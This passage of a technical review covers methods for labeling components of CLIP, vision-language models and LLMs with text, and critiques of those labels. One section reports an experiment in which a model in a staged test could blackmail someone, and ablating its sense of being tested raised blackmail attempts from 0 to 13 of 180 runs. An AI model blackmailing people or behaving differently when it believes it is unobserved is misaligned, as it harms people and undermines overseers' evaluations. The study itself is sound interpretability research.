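3. For each text, take the dot product with every head output and compute the variance of the results. Choose the text with the highest variance.
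4. Subtract from every head output its part along the chosen text, and do the same to every text vector.
5. Return to step 3 until the list has the desired length.

Suppose a head's outputs on four images, after subtracting their average, are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains three texts.

| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
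| a: "red" | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| b: "beach at sunset" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| c: "sand" | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

For "beach at sunset", the four dot products are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, so their variance, the average of their squares, is 1.46. "Red" has the highest variance, so it becomes the first label. It explains 80 percent of the outputs' total variance of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Subtracting the "red" direction leaves (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "sand" is the next label.

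The remaining vector for "beach at sunset" points in the same direction as "sand" but is only 0.6 long. The published algorithm does not rescale it to length 1. If it did, the two texts would tie. Step 3 therefore also favors texts with longer remaining vectors, so it doesn't always choose the one that explains the most variance. This seems sensible, since it penalizes texts whose meaning lies mostly outside the head's space or that an earlier label has already covered.

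If "red" were missing from the pool, "beach at sunset" would become the first label and explain 58 percent of the variance. "Sand" would again come second, and the two together would explain all the variance, just as "red" and "sand" do. We therefore can't use the share of variance explained to decide which list describes the head better.

Variance also doesn't depend on sign. An output of (−2, 0) counts as much toward "red" as an output of (2, 0). The label therefore means that the head distinguishes images along this direction, but on a particular image the head may push the representation away from "red".

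### Which heads have a clear subject

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads with a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. Some of the resulting lists stick to one theme. The top five texts for one head in layer 22 describe a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other heads have lists of letters, animals or places such as Arizona, Alberta and Seoul. The list for head 7 in layer 22, which the researchers don't single out, contains winter, spring, autumn and summer scenes, followed by "Posed shot".

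Even a good list of texts can fit several names. The researchers call one head "counting", and its top texts include descriptions of an image with four people and one with six subjects. But the list also includes "An image of the number 10" and "The number fifteen", so the head may respond to written numbers as well as to the number of things in a picture. When the researchers used this head alone to search for images similar to one with two objects, it returned other images with two objects. This supports the name "counting" for that image, but a few retrieved pictures aren't enough to show how the head responds to digits. The same name can also fit several heads, since at least four in layers 21 and 22 have lists made up mostly of colors.

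Many heads have no clear subject. The list for head 10 in layer 20 consists of a bowl, a bottle, "Nostalgic pathways", a laptop and "Reflective ocean view". TextSpan returns a list of the requested length for any head, even if none of the descriptions fit. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations, though the list alone doesn't show which one applies: the head has no coherent property, the pool lacks the right description, or the head has a clear role only in combination with others.

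### What the candidate pool contributes

After a first round, the researchers noticed certain patterns in the results and asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the same kind to add to the pool, such as colors and letters. This makes a color head easier to recognize, because five different colors can now fill its top five places. The researchers could not make such additions for properties that nobody noticed in the first round.

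To test the texts as a whole, the researchers replaced each head's output with its projection onto the chosen texts and held everything outside the last four attention layers at its average. With 60 texts per head, ViT-L-14 reached 72.77 percent on ImageNet, close to its normal 75.25. This is weaker evidence for the labels than it may appear, because each head computes only 64 numbers before its output matrix. Its outputs therefore vary along roughly 64 independent directions, and almost any 60 different texts would cover most of that space. Results for shorter lists are more informative. ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length tested, from 10 to 60. A pool of 28,767 descriptions written for the ImageNet categories was more accurate still with short lists, but its advantage nearly disappeared at 60.

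The gap between image and text vectors also complicates labeling. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP's image vectors form one narrow cone and its text vectors another, so two unrelated images tend to be more similar to each other than an image is to a text. The raw similarity between a component and a sentence therefore partly reflects the difference between the cones. TextSpan avoids half of this problem, because a constant offset in a head's outputs doesn't affect their variance, but it does not center the text vectors. If a head's outputs vary along the direction that all texts share, every candidate text scores higher, and the first one chosen accounts for that variation regardless of its meaning.

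### Removing a spurious cue

Labels are more convincing when they predict what happens after an intervention. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photos of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds, and models often classify the bird by its background. Gandelsman and colleagues labeled each head by hand from its TextSpan list, then mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads they had labeled as tracking location. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads and kept the best result from five attempts.

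| Model | Intact | Location heads ablated | Best of five random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

In ViT-L-14, accuracy for landbirds on water rose by 25 points, while accuracy for waterbirds on water fell by only one. This is good evidence that the location heads, as a group, carry the background cue, although the best attempt at random ablation also raised accuracy for landbirds on water by 10 points. Accuracy for waterbirds on water fell further in ViT-H-14, from 69.8 to 62.3 percent.

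### Locating a text in the image

The sum over patches instead shows which parts of an image bring it closer to a given text. The researcher takes the dot product of each patch's contribution with the text vector and draws the results as a heatmap. Applying a threshold turns the heatmap into a segmentation, which divides the image into object and background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this method assigned 75.2 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 percent for the best of six earlier methods. On mean intersection over union, which penalizes both missed and extra areas, it scored 54.5, and the best earlier method scored 47.5.

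The same calculation for a single head can be used to check its label. On a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the text that best matched the output of one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to that match. However, a patch position in a late layer also holds information that earlier attention layers moved there from elsewhere in the image. The patches that contribute most therefore show where the head read the information, which is usually but not necessarily where it appears in the image.

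### Neurons and their second-order effects

CLIP's neurons need a different approach, because the direct contributions of the MLPs are nearly constant. Removing a neuron and measuring the total effect isn't much better, since other parts compensate, as they do in language models. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead follow the neuron's output through the later attention heads and from there straight to the image vector:

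second-order effect = sum over later heads and positions of (p · α) · (P · W_VO · w)

Here w is the neuron's value vector and p is its activation at a position. A later head multiplies the neuron's output by the attention weight α and transforms it with W_VO. Only p and α depend on the image.

In layer 9 of ViT-B-32, removing the second-order effects of all neurons left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6 percent, compared with 52.3 percent after removing their total effects. The second-order effects are also easier to label. Each neuron has a large effect on fewer than 2 percent of images, and replacing the effect with a single direction per neuron hardly changed accuracy. That direction explained about 48 percent of the variance in the second-order effects, compared with 11 percent for the best single direction for the total effects.

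Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. Neuron 2914 shows how much the chosen texts depend on the pool of candidates. With common words, its top texts were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". With image descriptions, the top texts described a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a caricature of a celebrity and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. Vehicles appear in both lists, and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats. The suit and the dog would be hard to guess from the first list, and a single short name for the neuron would be wrong with either pool.

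If the same neurons in these mixtures push toward both "deer" and some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP label it "deer". To test this, the researchers collected words for such objects from the neurons' text lists, had a language model write scenes around them, and had an image generator draw the scenes. CLIP chose "deer" over "dog" for about 23 percent of the dog images. The rate was 0.3 percent with words from random neurons and 3.3 percent with words chosen for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. For the four other pairs of classes, the success rate was 5 to 8 percent, still higher than with the alternatives in every case. The text lists therefore contain information about errors that the class names alone don't reveal, though most individual predictions fail.

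### Sparse lists of concepts

SpLiCE applies a similar decomposition to CLIP's complete image vector. Its pool contains 15,000 concepts, the most frequent single words and two-word phrases in LAION, a public collection of images with captions, after some filtering. To close the gap between the cones, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from each image and the average concept vector from each concept, then rescale everything to length 1. They then look for weights w that minimize

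‖C w − z‖² + 2λ · (sum of the weights), with no weight below zero

where z is the image vector and the columns of C are the concepts. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and a larger λ gives a shorter list. They usually obtained 5 to 20 concepts per image. They rule out negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite: "not tiger" describes almost nothing. Allowing them improved the reconstruction slightly but brought in concepts that were absent from the image.

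Classification with the reconstructed vectors worked almost as well as with the originals, but the reconstructions were often no closer in direction to the original vectors than those built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the list captures the meaning of the image and omits information without semantic content. They may be right, but classification tests only the kinds of meaning that the categories require, and some of the missing information may have a meaning that the pool lacks words for. For example, many ImageNet categories are species such as the red-breasted merganser, which one or two common words can't describe, and the researchers found that adding the category names to the pool improved accuracy significantly.

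Averaging the lists over many images can reveal problems in a dataset. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the category "woman", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Prompted by these labels, the researchers looked through the images and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

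Concepts can also be edited by changing their weights. On photos of celebrities, setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy from 88 to 69 percent at detecting glasses, but only from 97 to 96 percent at classifying gender. This edit changes the reconstructed vector after CLIP has finished, so it shows that the concept can be separated in the output without identifying which component put it there.

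### Image models without a text encoder

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) translates these models' components into CLIP's space. A program first traces the computation backward from the output and splits it into contributions from attention heads and MLPs. The researchers then train one linear map per component so that the translated contributions add up to CLIP's vector for the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, so that a component that mainly represents shape doesn't appear to mainly represent texture after translation.

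DeiT, a classifier trained on ImageNet, allows a direct check of the translation because its last layer contains a vector for each category. The researchers ran TextSpan on these vectors to get the ten category names that best describe each component, then repeated it in CLIP's space after translation. On average, 18.5 percent of the names matched, compared with 8 percent when a single map was used for all components. Two random lists of ten from 1,000 categories would share about 1 percent, so the translation preserves some information. In one example, the original list contained furniture and rooms, such as "wardrobe", "desk" and "library", while the translated list had "filing cabinet" and "bathtub" but also "snorkel" and "red wolf". Some of the changed names are near-synonyms, which the count treats as failures, but a single translated label is still weak evidence of what a component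 represents.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components of the ImageNet-trained models represent the same property, and that components of the larger models, Swin and MaxVit, often respond to a property only in combination. They therefore recommend scoring every component for every property instead of naming each component. These scores suit tasks that need only a ranking, such as choosing which heads to ablate.

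### The Concept Consistency Score

Deciding by eye whether a head's TextSpan list has a clear subject doesn't scale to many models, so *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) automates the judgment. ChatGPT, guided by five hand-labeled examples, names what a head's top five texts have in common. Three other language models then judge whether each text fits that name. The head's Concept Consistency Score (CCS) is the number of texts, from 0 to 5, that all three accept. Across six models, the share of heads in the last four layers with a perfect score ranged from 16.7 percent in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 to 32.8 percent in a ViT-L-14 trained on LAION.

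The score measures how well a head's list of texts matches its name, so a vague name makes a high score easy to get. Several heads with perfect scores are named "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which almost any caption would fit. In an earlier study, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) checked by hand how many heads had at least three texts that matched their label. In a ViT-B-32 trained on the DataComp dataset, 14.5 percent did. The later scores imply about 63 percent for the same model. The labels may have changed between the two studies, but a difference this large means that whether a head counts as "interpretable" depends heavily on who names it and who checks the name.

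To test whether consistent heads matter more, Madasu and colleagues disabled them by setting their attention weights to zero. They compared the effect with that of disabling the heads that scored 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, for four of the models.

| Model | Intact | Heads with score 5 disabled | Heads with score 0 or 1 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
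| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 78.1% | 63.9% | 76.4% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 82.8% | 78.9% | 75.4% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 86.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 88.3% | 86.5% | 88.2% |

The researchers conclude that consistent heads are critical to performance. On CIFAR-100 and a set of food photos, disabling them did more damage than disabling inconsistent heads in all six models, but on CIFAR-10 this was true in only three. The two groups also differ in size. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, ten heads have a score of 5 and only four have a score of 0 or 1. A second comparison, with equal numbers of randomly chosen heads, removes the size difference and still favors the conclusion, but it doesn't account for depth. Six of the ten consistent heads in that model are in the last layer, where direct effects are large, while ten heads chosen at random from the rest would include fewer than two last-layer heads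 on average.

A test of individual concepts is more persuasive. In a ViT-B-16, disabling the location heads lowered accuracy at naming the country where a photo was taken from 22.8 to 14.1 percent, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The damage matches the label, which supports the claim that these heads play a role in recognizing locations. The pattern was much weaker for objects. Disabling a ViT-B-32's object heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for color heads.

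Madasu and colleagues also report that consistent heads amplify social bias. They gave the models neutral prompts such as "A photo of biologist" for 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew, which rises the more the retrieved faces over-represent one group. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, disabling the consistent heads lowered the skew by race from 64.6 to 55.6 on one dataset of faces. Most of the other reductions on that dataset were smaller, and in OpenAI's ViT-L-14 the skew by race rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8. On a second dataset, the skew by gender in ViT-B-16 rose from 0.8 to 2.0. The bias results also lack a comparison with disabling random heads. Damaging a model can reduce skew by making its retrieval less selective, so the claim that these heads are the main source of the bias goes beyond the evidence.

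### Image patches inside language models

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, combine an image encoder such as CLIP's with a language model. A small trained network, the connector, converts each patch vector into a vector that the language model processes as if it were a token. Because the language model has an unembedding matrix, a researcher can apply the logit lens at a patch's position. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the patches come before the question and can't attend to it, so the words in the readout depend only on the image. For patches showing a plate, the readout was not useful in early layers, but from the middle layers on it contained "plate", "white" and "round".

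*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that even in the best layer for each image, only 23.7 percent of the patches on an object decoded to the object's correct name. This figure undercounts good readouts because the decoded words were often more specific than the name. The same study ablated the patches on and around the object, about 33 on average, and the model became much worse at identifying it. Ablating 40 patches chosen at random or by a standard attribution method impaired identification less. The information used to identify the object is therefore at these positions, including many where the lens doesn't return the name.

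The unembedding matrix causes part of the problem. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patch readouts from layers 26 to 28 were mostly commas, articles and prepositions. After a direction common to text in general was removed, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". The matrix also favors words that come next over words that describe the patch. *LatentLens* reports that the logit lens returned "potato" for an image containing the printed word "couch".

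Another objection is that the decoded meaning may come from the language model rather than the image encoder. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that patch vectors match words poorly when they enter the language model but often decode to relevant words at its output, and concluded that the language model translates them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) argues that the unembedding matrix can't distinguish what the image encoder supplied from what the language model added. The paper instead looks up the nearest vectors among the model's input embeddings, which it can do before the first layer runs.

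*LatentLens* suggests that the poor match at the input arises partly because patches are compared with input embeddings, which represent words without context, whereas a patch vector already reflects a whole scene. The method runs about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stores the hidden states of their words at eight layers. It then finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to the patch vector and returns their words with the phrases they came from, for example "clocks" in a phrase about a stone tower. Averaged over 15 models, GPT-5 judged at least one of the top five words to be related to the image for 68 percent of patches with this method, compared with 32 percent with input embeddings and 24 percent with the logit lens. Patch vectors entering the language model were usually closest to text states from its middle layers, often layer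 8 or 16, which explains why input embeddings work poorly. In late layers, the logit lens did well in some models, reaching 60 to 80 percent in those built on the language model OLMo.

The 68 percent counts every patch for which the judge decided that at least one of five words fit, even if that word described something elsewhere in the image, so it is not the share of patches with a correct label. Two of the study's experiments show how lenient this test is. When the connector had barely begun training, the judge still accepted about 12 percent of patches. For a model trained only to identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image, the judge accepted about 38 percent, mostly because of generic words such as "upper" and "background". The advantage over the other two lookups is still large, since the same judge evaluated all three.

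Like TextSpan, the method can return only phrases from its collection. These describe everyday scenes, and the researchers warn that the method may do poorly on scientific images or non-Western settings. Using 1 percent of the phrases lowered the share of accepted patches only from 72 to 67 percent in three models, but it made the descriptions less precise. The exact words are also somewhat arbitrary. Retraining the same connector with a different random seed changed about half of the top five words for a patch, although the new words had similar meanings. An auditor should therefore rely on the theme of the list rather than its first entry. Nobody has yet tested whether the patches this method can name affect the model's answers more than the patches it can't.

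## How much of a label comes from the method

A vocabulary projection returns a ranked list of words for any vector, even a meaningless one, so a label may come from the method rather than the component. Three other arguments support this charge of circularity: a lens built from effects on the output tends to agree with the output, researchers often test word labels by counting words, and readers find themes in arbitrary lists. Each of the four arguments weakens some of the published evidence, but a control can address each one.

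### The top tokens of a random direction

Suppose a vector points in a random direction, and a vocabulary has 128,000 tokens whose vectors are independent and equally long. The tokens' scores then follow a bell curve. If Q(z) is the share of the curve that lies more than z standard deviations above the mean, the expected number of tokens above z is

128,000 · Q(z)

This gives 4.1 tokens at z = 4, 0.7 at z = 4.4 and 0.04 at z = 5, so the top token usually lands a little above 4. A standard approximation for the average of the largest of N values, with Euler's constant γ ≈ 0.577, is

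√(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N)) = 4.85 − 0.40 = 4.45

It is slightly higher than the exact value of about 4.4. A single measurement that far above average would be remarkable, but the highest of 128,000 almost always reaches that level by chance.

For a random vector, the tenth token should score about 3.8, or 85 percent as much as the first. For the critique vector of Phan and colleagues, the tenth token scored 88 percent as much as the first. If the average score was near zero, the scores alone don't distinguish that vector from a random one. The evidence for its label is that several of the top words express disagreement.

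Related words in a list are weaker evidence than they seem, because similar words tend to have similar vectors. This similarity barely lowers the top score, since even 10,000 independent tokens would give an average maximum of 3.9, but it makes random lists look meaningful. Suppose "spider" tops the list for a random direction, and its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the vector for "spiders". "Spiders" then has about an 8 percent chance of scoring high enough for the top ten, roughly a thousand times the chance of an unrelated token. Several forms of one word should therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

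A random hidden state also produces a top token, but not a confident prediction. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures needed to check this for Llama-2 70B, whose 32,000 token vectors have an average length of 1.52. If we ignore the learned rescaling in the last normalization, a random state would give logits with a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the softmax would be about as uncertain as a choice among 10,000 equally likely tokens. In the first half of the layers, Wendler and colleagues measured an uncertainty equivalent to about 16,000 tokens, so those readouts are no sharper than chance. In the middle layers the figure was only 2 to 4 tokens, which a random direction would not produce, although a sharp readout can still be wrong.

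Searching many readouts also raises the odds of finding a word by chance. A word chosen beforehand has a 25 in 128,000 chance of appearing among the top 25 tokens of a random list. A prompt of 200 tokens read at 25 layers gives 5,000 lists, and if these were independent, the word would appear in at least one of them 62 percent of the time. Real lists at neighboring layers and positions overlap, which lowers this figure, but accepting any of ten related words raises it. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses, they avoided most of this problem by fixing the concept and the position in advance and searching only across layers.

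The simplest control is to run the same procedure on random vectors or weights, as Geva and colleagues did for neurons and Elhelo and Geva did for attention heads. Both found clearly fewer patterns in the random versions than in the real components. But random vectors can be too weak a baseline, because real hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared SAE features with random vectors that had the same covariance, meaning the same pattern of variation. They also counted the features whose J-lens readouts were peaked enough to pass a baseline. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, the share never exceeded about 15 percent.

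Rotation is a stricter control for a whole set of directions. Gurnee and colleagues applied one random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but breaks their connection to the model's weights. They then looked for attention heads that amplify the vectors in a set and keep each one distinct from the others when copying it. The best heads for the real vectors did clearly better on both measures than the best heads for the rotated ones. Since both sets have the same lengths and angles, the difference must come from how the real vectors relate to the model's weights. The test doesn't show whether any single vector has the right name.

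An untrained network can be a control for the whole procedure, but randomizing all the weights also destroys the similarity between related words' vectors, so the lists will look less meaningful than they should. A better control keeps the trained unembedding matrix and randomizes the weights before it. The barely trained connector in *LatentLens* comes close to this.

### Agreement with the model's output

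The J-lens measures average effects on the output, and the tuned lens learns to match the output. Both should therefore predict what a model writes, so successful predictions are weak evidence that a label is right. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the readout of a late layer. Across 14 categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model did. The researchers acknowledge that the lens's construction makes some agreement likely. The test is useful for catching coding errors, but any lens that roughly copied the output step would also pass.

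Wendler and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama-2 passes through English on the way to a Chinese answer. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final Chinese word, so it would remove the English they were looking for.

A harder test uses concepts that appear in neither the input nor the output, as in the six sets of prompts on which the J-lens did best. The J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so it probably didn't find these concepts by predicting the answer. Keeping the concept out of the prompt matters as much as keeping it out of the answer. In another experiment, where the models copied an unrelated sentence, mentioning a concept earlier in the prompt was enough to put it at the top of the readout on most trials. Explicitly telling the models to concentrate on the concept added only modestly to this effect.

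Another way to control for the input is to keep the text the same and change the question. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a passage that led up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readouts. When they asked what part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions in the passage. Since the passage was the same, the difference must come from the question, but the question mentioned parts of speech, which may have prompted the word.

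A readout can show a concept that is absent from both input and output even if the model never used it as an intermediate step. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so a state that already contains the answer would also score high for "France". The reviewer thinks this is unlikely in Sonnet 4.5, because swapping the country takes effect at earlier layers than swapping the capital, but suspects that it happened in some of the Qwen prompts. The problem is less likely to affect prompts whose intermediate concept has little to do with the answer, such as "spider" and "eight".

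Another safeguard is to find the concept without using the lens. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for the unspoken concept from average hidden states, then split it into a part made of J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part for that of another concept changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of the prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on only 28 percent, even though it held most of the variance. Because the concept vectors were built without the lens, this result is better evidence than agreement between the lens and the output.

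### Testing words with words

A label made from output words has an advantage in any test that counts output words. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared vocabulary labels with labels made from the inputs that activate a component, each kind did best on the test most similar to the method used to make it. Neither result shows that one kind of label is more accurate in general.

The problem is more serious when researchers draw conclusions about a model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues studied a staged scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail someone. When they ablated the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent. The reviewer objects that deleting these words from the output vocabulary might also have produced a large drop. The researchers had also picked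 the words from readouts on the same six prompts they used for the test, so the result is untested on new prompts.

The model's actions are a better measure, because a blackmail attempt can occur without any of the ablated words. Attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. The reviewer expects part of this effect to be real but considers it confounded, because whether a model writes that it is in a test will influence what it does next.

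An experiment can avoid this circularity by measuring an outcome that the label predicts but that contains none of the label's words. In one of the paper's experiments, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice and answer with only the letter A or B. The readout contained words such as "switch", and swapping the contents for the two strategies changed the answer to the other letter. Suppressing a word can't explain this change, because the model didn't have to write any of those words.

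In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the terms of causal inference to state the general rule that evidence of one kind does not support a claim of a stronger kind. Being able to decode refusal from a layer doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the layer and the refusal. Likewise, a description that correctly predicts when a feature activates on new text shows an association but leaves the feature's causal role open.

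### Themes that readers supply

Someone still has to name each list of tokens, and people are good at finding connections. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that automatic descriptions can score well even on random structure, and Chang and colleagues (2009), who found that people give meaningful names to arbitrary clusters of words. Language models do this too. GPT-4o, for example, described patterns in attention heads that students could not see.

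A reader's instructions can make this more likely. Gurnee and colleagues told an automated auditing agent to look for themes and families of related words in J-lens readouts, and to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or nearby positions. This is sensible advice for generating hypotheses, but a word that appears at three neighboring layers is not three independent findings, because each layer's state is the previous state plus an addition. The agent did not accept every suggestion. In one transcript, it found only "weak, ambiguous evidence" that the model suspected a test.

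Selected examples make the problem worse. Gurnee and colleagues say that lists in the middle layers are typically readable but that some make no sense to them, and they have not measured how many. Without that number, a reader can't tell how often an apt-looking list should arise by luck. Researchers who report ten good labels should also report how many components they examined.

A blind test can check how much of a label comes from the method. The researcher mixes readouts from real components with readouts from random vectors, hides which is which, and asks a reader to label each one or answer "no pattern". A second reader then tries to pick the list each label came from out of five, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The researcher can also shuffle the labels among components in the same layer. If a label fits its new list about as well as its old one, it is too vague.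 The label "Descriptions", given to several CLIP heads with perfect consistency scores, would probably fail this test.

*The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, analyzes only the last ten layers, where word pieces in Latin letters appear in examples. Leaving out early layers is reasonable because the logit lens is unreliable there. But choosing layers by where the expected tokens appear can make a pattern look more regular than it is. Choosing the layers on one set of prompts and counting tokens on another would avoid this.

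### Frequent, long and rare tokens

Some tokens rank high for reasons unrelated to the component. Frequent words are the best-known case. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens dominate tuned-lens readouts in early layers, and that rarer, more fitting words replace them later. The paper interprets the early tokens as statistical guesses the model makes before it has enough information. But if the tuned lens's constant term dominates the early layers of these models, as it did in Sonnet 4.5, those tokens may come from the lens rather than the model.

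One correction is to average the readouts for many unrelated texts and subtract the result, so that a token counts only if it ranks higher than usual. Another is to compare a word with other words in the same readout. To measure whether a model represents its situation as a test, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". This removes anything that raises all the words equally. In their template lens, which has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, a few words kept appearing where they made no sense. The researchers removed those words from the list, but they acknowledge that this is not a principled solution.

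The length of a token's vector also affects its score. The score is a dot product, so longer vectors produce more extreme positive and negative scores. In Llama-2 70B, the lengths average 1.52 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a token two standard deviations above average has a vector 30 percent longer. For a random direction, that token is about 40 times as likely as one of average length to reach the level of a typical top score. Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector removes this advantage. The original scores are right for a claim about output, because the model uses the longer vector when it produces output, but a claim about content should still be true after the division.

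Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that a model rarely or never saw during training, such as the username "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2's vocabulary. Like other rare tokens, many of them have similar vectors, so a state that points slightly toward those vectors can return many of them at once. A reader might mistake the resulting list for a hidden concept. Checking how often the tokens occur in ordinary text usually exposes the problem.

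### English words in multilingual models

The longest-running dispute over artifacts of the labeling method is about whether models "think in English". Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English, prompts such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. They used 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, were single tokens, so they could read off both probabilities. Neither word was likely in the first half of the layers. The probability of "flower" rose sharply in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

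Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words happen to lie closest to those concepts. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and back. Through layer 70 of the 80-layer model, only a small part of the hidden state pointed toward output words, and this part grew when the decoded words switched from English to Chinese.

The reviewer raises a simpler possibility. English and Chinese words for the same thing probably have similar vectors, and the English ones may be slightly longer because English is more common. Suppose the state points equally toward both words, but the English vector is 15 percent longer, which is one standard deviation in Llama-2 70B. If the Chinese word scores 20, the English word scores 23, and the softmax makes it 20 times as probable. The method would then label the state as English even if it contained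 only the concept of a flower and no language.

Vector length cannot explain why the Chinese word scores higher by the final layer, because the token vectors are the same at every layer. The state must gain information about the language between the earlier layers and the last. It is unclear whether the earlier state favors English or is neutral, with the English word scoring higher only because its vector is longer. Repeating the test with scores divided by vector length would help settle this, as would using word pairs in which the English vector is shorter.

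Tokenization may also affect which language appears first. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose with that of English or before it, whereas for words in other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French and 13 percent of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own token for the word. But in the translation task, Chinese still came after English even though the Chinese words were also single tokens, so tokenization is not the whole explanation.

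Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which has the most multilingual training. Nouns and verbs were more likely than grammatical words to appear in English first. They counted words spelled the same in both languages separately, since "water" in a readout could be either English or Dutch. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches, but such sums still favor languages with more listed synonyms.

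Schut and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the lens. They steered the models toward topics such as animals, using vectors computed from sentences in different languages. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Longer token vectors can't easily explain this, because the researchers computed the steering vectors from hidden states. But the models may process English sentences better and so produce cleaner vectors from them, which would be a weaker kind of English bias.

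Newer work supports a default toward English but shows that it is not universal. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) tracks the total probability of groups of tokens. With English as the source language and Norwegian Nynorsk as the target, English function words rose from 1 percent at layer 16 to 47 percent at layer 22, then fell to 3 percent by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 10 percent or less through layer 23. Patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, showed changes starting at about the same layers. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and other well-represented languages in Latin script, and settles on the target language later. Some of the English may be left over from the input, since the source language in these examples was English.

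*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that CAT-Thinking, a Japanese reasoning model, showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers on, even for a question in English. The other two models, Qwen-3 and Swallow, showed many Chinese tokens. The paper treats these readouts as suggestive, which is sensible because readouts from early layers are noisy.

Together, the steering and patching results suggest that the English bias in several models is more likely to be real than purely an artifact of vector length. They do not justify labeling a middle-layer state "English" whenever an English word tops its readout. If the top word is "flower", that is good evidence that the state represents the concept of a flower, but much weaker evidence that it represents the English language.

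### A fixed map and a trained probe

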